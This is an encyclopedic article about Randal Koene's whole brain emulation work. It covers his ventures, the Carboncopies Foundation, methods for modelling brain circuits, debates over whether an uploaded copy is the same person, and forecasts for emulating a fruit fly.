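Koene used the name Neuralink for two ventures: NeuraLink Co. and neuralink.org, a non-profit neural-interfaces project that he says he ran in 2015. The press first reported on Musk's company Neuralink in March 2017, when Fortune published *Elon Musk’s New Startup Wants to Merge Human Brains With Computers* (2017). Koene has since written that his project's name seems to have reappeared as the name of Musk's company. Musk had invested in Halcyon while Koene worked there, but that does not establish that Musk's company grew out of Koene's ventures.

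Musk bought the name "Neuralink" from Pedram Mohseni, a professor of electrical engineering, and his scientific partner, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Engineering's Pedram Mohseni talks about research on electronic brain chip* (2017). They were developing a chip to treat traumatic brain injury and did not realise they were selling to Musk. Koene was also using the name by autumn 2012, more than four years before the first reports of Musk's company. It is an obvious name for a device that links neurons to something else, so several groups could have thought of it independently.

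### Itskov and the New York congress

Itskov also founded the 2045 Initiative, in February 2011. Its main project, Avatar, was to start with a robot body that a person could control through a brain-computer interface. Later stages would keep a brain alive outside its natural body and, finally, transfer the person's mind to an artificial brain. According to Popular Science, Koene secured Itskov's backing within months of Halcyon's closure, but Koene dates his work for the initiative from early 2012, when Halcyon was still open. He became the initiative's science director.

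The initiative held a congress at Lincoln Center in New York on 15 and 16 June 2013, according to *The world according to Itskov*. Koene helped Itskov organise it, and the initiative invited neuroscientists among his advisers and contacts to explain neural prostheses and the technologies emulation would need. Theodore Berger received a standing ovation for his work on a hippocampal prosthesis. Ed Boyden of MIT spoke about tools for recording and controlling neurons, and Michel Maharbiz of Berkeley presented neural dust.

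The same programme included a talk on uploading consciousness by quantum teleportation and an interfaith dialogue with a yoga master, a rabbi, a Tibetan lama and a retired Orthodox archbishop. A visitor who wrote about the event in the American Alliance of Museums' *Do You Want to Live Forever?* had expected robots, space and nanotechnology, but found that the main subject was "in a word, immortality".

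Jose Carmena, a Berkeley neuroscientist who also worked on neural dust, told Popular Science that he and the other scientists who came were trying to get wealthy people to invest in important questions. He said that uploaders and neuroscientists both want to record from as many neurons as possible, but that this "doesn't mean we have the same goal". Carmena's field might gain a rich donor, and Koene gained evidence that serious people were working on each part of the problem.

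That second benefit also made some researchers uneasy, because they worried that a cautious remark about what might be technically possible would look like an endorsement of uploading. Dillow and Krasnove (2013), in *This is what the world will look like in 2045*, noted that speaking at the congress did not imply a "blanket endorsement" of Avatar, but added that the list of speakers lent the event some intellectual weight. Koene went further in his own review, writing that the speakers had presented technological solutions that, at least in principle, "substantiate the scientific and technical feasibility" of Avatar. A speaker who had come to discuss better electrodes could fairly object to that claim.

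Some of the reluctance was scientific. Rafael Yuste, the Columbia neuroscientist whose proposal for a brain activity map helped inspire the US government's BRAIN Initiative, told Popular Science that understanding a brain is very different from building one. He said that the brain's physical material might matter, or that random events within it might make it impossible to replicate. Jeff Lichtman, who maps connectomes at Harvard, said that making a brain of silicon "does not seem crazy to me". He thought the uploading movement had helped neuroscience, though he expected life inside a computer to be boring.

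### Kernel, 2014 to 2017

Koene says that he stopped working closely with the initiative in late 2013 and that from 2014 he worked with Bryan Johnson on a plan for a neurotechnology company, consulting many of the scientists who had been involved in the congress. Johnson had sold his payments company, Braintree, to PayPal for $800 million in 2013, according to the Milken Institute's *Bryan Johnson*. The two men wanted an interface that could carry a great deal of information to and from a human brain. It would lead to neural prostheses, then to enhanced mental abilities, and ultimately to whole brain emulation. Koene also advised Johnson's investment fund on how to judge companies whose value depends on difficult science.

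The result was Kernel. According to Business Day's *Can a R1.5bn helmet unlock the secrets of the mind?* (2021), Johnson founded it in 2015 to develop surgical implants that would pass information between people and computers, and discussed a partnership with Musk early on. Neurotech Reports' *New Details Emerge on Neuralink and Kernel Efforts* dates the launch to 2016 and puts Johnson's investment at $100 million, but cautions that reports of the figure vary.

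In September 2016 Kernel said that its long-term aim was to expand human intelligence and that it would start with patients who had cognitive disorders. Berger was its chief science officer, and Boyden sat on its advisory board. Both had spoken in New York, which supports Koene's claim that the company drew on his contacts. Koene is the only source for the rest of what he says about his role, including the goal of emulation.

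Kernel's plan had begun to change by February 2017. Johnson (2017) announced in *Kernel Acquires KRS to Build Next-Generation Neural Interfaces* that the company was buying KRS and that Boyden and Adam Marblestone were joining its efforts. Marblestone had written several papers on the physical limits of recording from whole brains, and Koene had recommended them to Muehlhauser in 2014. Johnson said Marblestone would look for ways to gather more comprehensive neural data "with less invasive approaches".

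By 2021 Kernel was making two brain interfaces that required no surgery, and Business Day described its product as a helmet. Avoiding surgery was a reasonable choice for a company that wanted many customers, since few healthy people would agree to a brain operation, but it took Kernel far from emulation. A sensor outside the skull picks up the combined effects of very large numbers of neurons, so it cannot measure the inputs and outputs of single cells or small circuits, which Koene's approach requires. Koene lists his work with Kernel as ending in 2017. He does not say why he left, though the change of direction would have given him a good reason.

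### Advisory work

Koene has also spent much of his time connecting other people's projects. In January 2014 he took a reporter from Popular Science to see Guy Paillet, a former IBM engineer who had co-invented an energy-efficient chip modelled on the brain's architecture. Paillet was negotiating to take over a struggling chip factory in the south of France, and he asked Koene to be scientific adviser, and possibly fund-raiser, on a related project. Koene asked whether the factory might make the Berkeley group's neural interfaces once the group had a working prototype. Paillet liked the idea, and Koene said afterwards that making such connections was what he did.

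That conversation fits with Koene's profile in The Org, a business directory, which lists him as a scientific adviser to Paillet's company, General Vision. The profile also mentions software work for the company Voxa and consulting for Cognigenics on collecting data from organoids, small pieces of tissue grown from stem cells. It gives no dates or results for either job.

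## The Carboncopies Foundation and Koene's case for emulation

Koene and the physicist Suzanne Gildert founded Carboncopies in 2010, the year he joined Halcyon. Carboncopies gave him a permanent base for introducing researchers to one another and working out what emulation still needed. Gildert had left by autumn 2012, according to East Bay Express. In 2014, Koene showed a visiting Popular Science reporter a chart of names in overlapping circles. The outer circle held people whose research happened to help emulation, and a smaller inner one held those who were "onboard".

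The foundation received non-profit status in 2017, according to *Carboncopies Foundation For Substrate Independent Minds Inc*, its profile on a donations website. Carboncopies' *Meet Our Team* lists Koene as president and chief science officer and says volunteers do all the work. The board includes Kenneth Hayworth, who co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, and the team includes Joe Strout, whose discussion group Koene joined in 1994. By December 2025 the team had nearly 100 members, many of them students or people with jobs elsewhere. Volunteers can write software, run workshops and maintain a roadmap, but they can't easily record from living brains, which probably explains why the foundation's own research is mostly computational.

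### Dividing the brain into small systems

In 2007 Koene attended the two-day workshop at Oxford that led to Sandberg and Bostrom's report. His biographies call that report the first roadmap to whole brain emulation. But he told Muehlhauser in 2014 that everyone involved more or less agreed it was not a roadmap, because it contained no worked-out plan and dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data. A structural map shows that one neuron connects to another, but it does not directly show how the second neuron responds or what other signals it needs before it fires.

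Koene instead starts by drawing a boundary around a piece of brain small enough to study, then decides which signals crossing it matter. An engineer testing an unknown chip would record its voltages and ignore its heat. In the brain, Koene expects that spike times will often be enough. Spikes carry information from the senses and drive the muscles, and their relative timing changes the connections that store memories. He called this expectation "strictly a hunch" and thought some circuits would need more detail, such as the types of receptor at each synapse.

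One then records the signals going in and out, and fits a function that turns the first into the second. Koene's example is a Volterra expansion, which for one input can take the form

y(t) = k₀ + Σᵢ k₁(i) x(t−i) + Σᵢ<ⱼ k₂(i,j) x(t−i) x(t−j) + …

Here x is 1 at any time step with an input spike and 0 otherwise, and y is the tendency of the output neuron to fire. The baseline is k₀, k₁(i) is the effect of a spike i steps ago, and k₂(i,j) is the extra effect of a pair of spikes. Suppose one spike adds 0.2 to y, but two spikes 10 milliseconds apart together add 0.7. Their separate effects total 0.4, so k₂ for that pair is 0.3.

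The number of terms grows quickly. If the last 100 time steps matter, there are 100 single effects, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples for just one input and one output. Engineers can reduce these numbers by assuming that effects change smoothly over time, but they still need small pieces and long recordings.

The last step is to connect the fitted functions, sending each piece's output to the right inputs elsewhere. This requires a connectome, so Koene's plan still needs the structural work and adds recordings to it. He suggested trying it first on a retina or a very small animal. Errors are a serious difficulty because a mistake in one piece becomes a false input to the next, and many brain circuits form loops. A recording also captures only what a circuit did at the time. If a memory never affected the recorded activity, the fitted function will not contain it, and someone would have to infer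 it from the structure.

### Berger's implant

The best example of the method is an implant that Theodore Berger's group at the University of Southern California built with researchers at Wake Forest University and reported in 2011. The team recorded signals entering and leaving part of the hippocampus while rats chose between levers in a memory task. They then programmed a chip to produce the outgoing signals when the incoming ones arrived.

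Next, the team disabled the natural circuit. East Bay Express says they used chemicals to cut the connection between two parts of the hippocampus, while Popular Science says they destroyed one of the hippocampus's layers. The rats could no longer do the task until the researchers switched on the implant. They lost the ability again when the researchers switched it off, so tissue recovery does not explain the result.

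Koene told Popular Science that the experiment showed one could analyse an unknown circuit and build a replacement, and that the brain is just a great many circuits. He was more cautious with East Bay Express, saying the result did not mean the chip stored meaningful memories. The implant also needs working tissue to learn from, which is a problem for a patient whose hippocampus is already damaged, but less so for someone copying a healthy brain. A larger limitation is that a chip that helps a rat choose the correct lever may still be far too inaccurate to handle everything else the rat remembers.

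Berger's group later reproduced the activity of other groups of neurons in primates, and by 2014 was adapting the implant for tests in people with epilepsy. Koene considers the hippocampal prosthesis promising but "currently quite primitive", according to notes from a question-and-answer session, Foresight Institute's *Neurotech*.

### Tests with artificial brains

It is hard to tell whether a model of a larger piece of tissue is right, because nobody knows the correct answer. Carboncopies' largest project, the Brain Emulation Challenge, avoids this problem by making artificial brains for researchers to copy. According to the December newsletter (Carboncopies, 2025), an extended version of NETMORPH grows the neurons, and the foundation's BrainGenix software selects synapses and trains the circuit to perform a hidden function. BrainGenix then simulates what microscopes and electrodes would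 record, including noise and other flaws.

Contestants receive only these data and return a working model. The main score depends on whether the model performs the hidden function, and further scores depend on how well it matches the original's activity and structure. Carboncopies acknowledges that success on an artificial brain does not guarantee success on a real one. The artificial brains contain only the mechanisms their programmers included, so a method could get a perfect score and still miss something that real neurons do. Failure would be more informative, because a method that can't recover a simple circuit from nearly ideal data has little chance with living tissue.

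In December 2025 the foundation was still preparing to launch the platform. In late 2026 its home page, *Advancing Research and Development for Whole Brain Emulation*, still listed the launch among its aims for the coming year.

Carboncopies also works with Hayworth's foundation on reading memories from preserved tissue. They offer $100,000 for the first demonstration of decoding a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses, and in November 2025 they gave $25,000 awards for four promising papers, each to the paper's first author. The definition of "non-trivial" is still under discussion. A journal club reviews the nominated papers, and by late 2026 it was meeting weekly. One session covered a 2026 paper by Lin and colleagues, in which a hibernation-like state removed about half the synapses in the mouse hippocampus but the memories survived. If that result holds generally, a decoder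 with a complete list of synapses will still have to work out which ones a memory depends on.

### Adaptability and competition with AI

Koene wants a more adaptable mind partly so that humans can keep up with competitors. He told Vice that machines already process streams of data people can't comprehend, and that humans may one day compete with AI, aliens or animals whose intelligence people have raised. All of them would change the world to suit their own goals.

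Koene (2011) makes an evolutionary case for emulation in *Embracing competitive developments*, the draft abstract of a book chapter. He argues that selection acts on everything, so the universe will come to belong largely to intelligent beings that can adapt to many environments. Evolution shaped human minds to help genes survive on Earth, he writes, but people care more about the survival of their own experiences, knowledge and ways of thinking, so they should look for ways to preserve them. Koene calls emulation the most conservative of six possible routes because it copies what the brain already does. He adds that it would give access to every operation in the mind, so people could try small changes and observe the effects.

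The argument moves too quickly from what will spread to what people should want. Koene's warning about self-modification also counts against it. He writes that a mind able to change its rewards may lose all purpose and become passive or destroy itself, and he suggests that truly general superintelligent AI may be impossible for this reason. An emulated person with full access to their own mind would face the same danger. Koene proposes making the changes gradually, which might reduce the risk but wouldn't remove it.

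By 2012 Koene saw AI that surpasses humans as a threat to the species. He thought it unrealistic to expect the worldwide cooperation needed to build a "friendly" superintelligence, and he thought it contradictory for a machine to learn freely yet keep an unchangeable friendly goal. He preferred a balance among minds of similar ability, like the one among people. The contradiction is doubtful, since an agent can learn a great deal about how to reach a goal without changing the goal. Emulation would also have to arrive in time to maintain the balance, and AI has since advanced much faster than emulation.

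### Whether the copy is the same person

None of this would help the person who uploads if the procedure killed them and made someone else. Many people think they would survive having their neurons replaced one by one, but not having their brain scanned, destroyed and rebuilt. Wiley and Koene (2015) argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that holding both views is inconsistent. They assume that both procedures work perfectly and produce artificial brains that are identical down to the last atom.

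They connect the two with an intermediate case, in which a tiny device beside every neuron learns its behaviour, and then all the devices take over at the same instant. This differs from scan-and-copy mainly in distance, since a scanned brain might be rebuilt across the room. But even a device beside a neuron is some 10 to 100 micrometres from the neuron's centre. Across the whole brain, these distances add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. Anyone who thinks distance matters has to say at what distance survival stops, or accept that a person survives partially, even though the resulting brains are identical.

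Wiley and Koene then apply the same reasoning to speed. Gradual replacement would require replacing 10,000 neurons a second to finish in 100 days, or a million a second to finish in one day. They see no principled speed at which survival could fail, and no measurement that could reveal the failure. They conclude that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy must have the same outcome. This does not establish that the outcome is survival, so someone could accept the argument and refuse both procedures.

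In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* (2025), Weber, a philosopher at the University of Western Australia, replies that the speed of replacement often affects whether an ordinary object survives. If a garage replaces a car's parts over several years, the owner still has the same car, but if it replaces them all overnight, the owner has a new one. Weber explains the difference by immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its later ones from within. The rest of the car carries on when one part changes, but when everything changes at once, very little of the old car helps produce the new one.

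This is a good reply to the claim that speed could matter only if we arbitrarily decided that it did. But people may not persist in the same way as cars. If a person is a pattern of information, as Koene has believed since reading Clarke, a scan that carries the pattern to a new brain might be enough of a connection for the person to persist. The question matters in practice for Hayworth's project, because a brain preserved after death has no ongoing activity for gradual replacement to take over, so its owner would have to rely on scan-and-copy.

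### The critics

George Lakoff, a cognitive linguist at Berkeley, objected in East Bay Express that thought depends on the body. He said that anger raises skin temperature by half a degree, which is why people say they are "boiling mad". Koene replied that a robot could provide a substitute body and that the brain processes every sensation anyway. He told Muehlhauser that an emulation might need at least the perception of limbs and sight, but that this would not be a fundamental obstacle. That seems right, though someone would also have to supply the signals that normally come from the gut, muscles and skin.

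Lakoff's other objection was that a model of the weather can't make anyone wet. Koene told Vice that experience is a kind of processing, so a copy of all the processing would include the experience. They disagree about whether a mind resembles a calculator, which really does add when simulated, or rain, which a simulation doesn't produce. The Berkeley philosopher John Searle told East Bay Express that the uploaders' work was "bullshit" and that they were living in a fantasy world, but he gave few specific objections for Koene to answer.

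Jack Gallant, a Berkeley neuroscientist, asked how anyone could measure and move consciousness without being able to define it. Koene answered that one can copy software line by line without understanding its design, just as a bricklayer can copy a bridge without being an architect. But nobody has a test for consciousness equivalent to checking whether the bridge stands.

In 2025 Koene offered a partial theory, the Transparent Anthropic Coordinate Transformation. In this theory, the brain builds a model of the world that includes a model of the self, and relates everything else to that self. Because the brain can't observe how it builds these models, the self seems to be a basic fact at the centre of experience. Carboncopies concludes that a faithful emulation would have subjective experience and could not merely behave as if it did. The theory gives a plausible reason why such a system would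 report having an inner point of view. It does not explain individual sensations, as Carboncopies admits, and it assumes that no awareness exists apart from the brain's reports of it, which a sceptic would deny.

Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist known for brain-machine interfaces, argued that no computer could reproduce consciousness because it comes from unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells. Koene told Muehlhauser that he could find no evidence for this. He said the brain counters unpredictability with bursts of spikes, coordinated rhythms and groups of neurons that do the same job. He also asked why the same interactions could not take place among billions of emulated components. Koene has the stronger argument, because an unpredictable system can still be computable. Computers run weather models, for example, even though nobody can forecast the weather months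 ahead.

Rafael Yuste's point that people understand many things they cannot build is harder to dismiss. Koene agreed with the Oxford report that an emulation probably would not need true randomness, which addresses one of Yuste's examples. Only a working emulation could settle Yuste's worry about the brain's physical material.

### Forecasts and the fruit fly

In 2011 Koene predicted the first substrate-independent mind within about twenty years, or around 2031. His forecast for the fruit fly, which he gave Muehlhauser in March 2014, was more careful. He said someone could propose a fly project in five to seven years if methods for recording brain activity improved as much over the next five years as methods for mapping connections had over the previous five. The project would then take another eight to ten years. He put the earliest likely date 15 to 17 years away, between 2029 and 2031.

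In an undated interview with Vice, Koene gave an estimate of ten years and said that "a worm's mind has already been uploaded". His foundation, Carboncopies, contradicted the claim about the worm in December 2025, when it stated that no validated working model of any brain existed, even for animals with a few hundred neurons.

Brain mapping has gone very well. A Princeton-led team has charted about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, and in 2025 a team led by the Janelia Research Campus published the complete central nervous system of a male fly, with 166,691 neurons. Researchers have also begun to turn these maps into models. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 125,000 fly neurons with a simple spiking model like those Koene used in Boston. They used it to predict which neurons would drive feeding and grooming, and experiments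 confirmed the predictions. The same year, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled more than 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system. They trained the model to detect motion in videos, and its activity matched findings from more than 25 earlier studies.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems combined these brain models with a simulated body. A video showed a virtual fly searching for banana and stopping to groom itself, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, who had co-founded Halcyon, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

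Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* rejected the claim. The body model already contained routines for walking and grooming, and the brain model only switched them on. The glowing neurons in the video came from Lappalainen's model, which uses a template drawn from many copies of the same circuit and does not describe any one fly's visual system. Carboncopies argues that an emulation must reproduce the brain's internal activity, and that an upload must also carry the individual's memories. This is a better and stricter standard than the one Koene applied to the worm in Vice.

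An experiment at the University of Washington supports the criticism. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton's team connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained it to walk. If a worm's wiring can make a virtual fly walk, walking is very weak evidence that a model has captured a fly's brain. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy". Connectome models also leave out the electrical properties of individual neurons and the chemicals that change how neurons communicate.

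Koene's 2014 forecast depended on activity recording catching up with mapping, which has not happened. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, identify experimental data as the main obstacle and say that nobody has recorded any animal's whole brain at single-neuron resolution. Koene (2025), in *From Structure to Self*, is more optimistic and writes that researchers can now record from every neuron in certain species, including worms and the larvae of zebrafish and fruit flies. They may define a complete recording differently, but Koene's examples do not include the adult fruit fly either.

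Even so, a fly emulation by 2031 remains possible. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes it as increasingly plausible that researchers could faithfully capture a brain of under a million neurons within the decade, for at most a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) also expects that scientists could re-create a small animal's brain function within several years. It features Anton Arkhipov, who co-wrote the 2025 report, so its estimate is not independent.

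The date will also depend on what counts as success. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) argue for a range of tests covering neural activity, behaviour, memory, skills and individual traits. A first fly emulation might pass some of these and fail others. The 2011 forecast looks much worse, because meeting it would mean going from an unfinished fly emulation to an emulation of a particular person in roughly five years. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a human about a million times as many.
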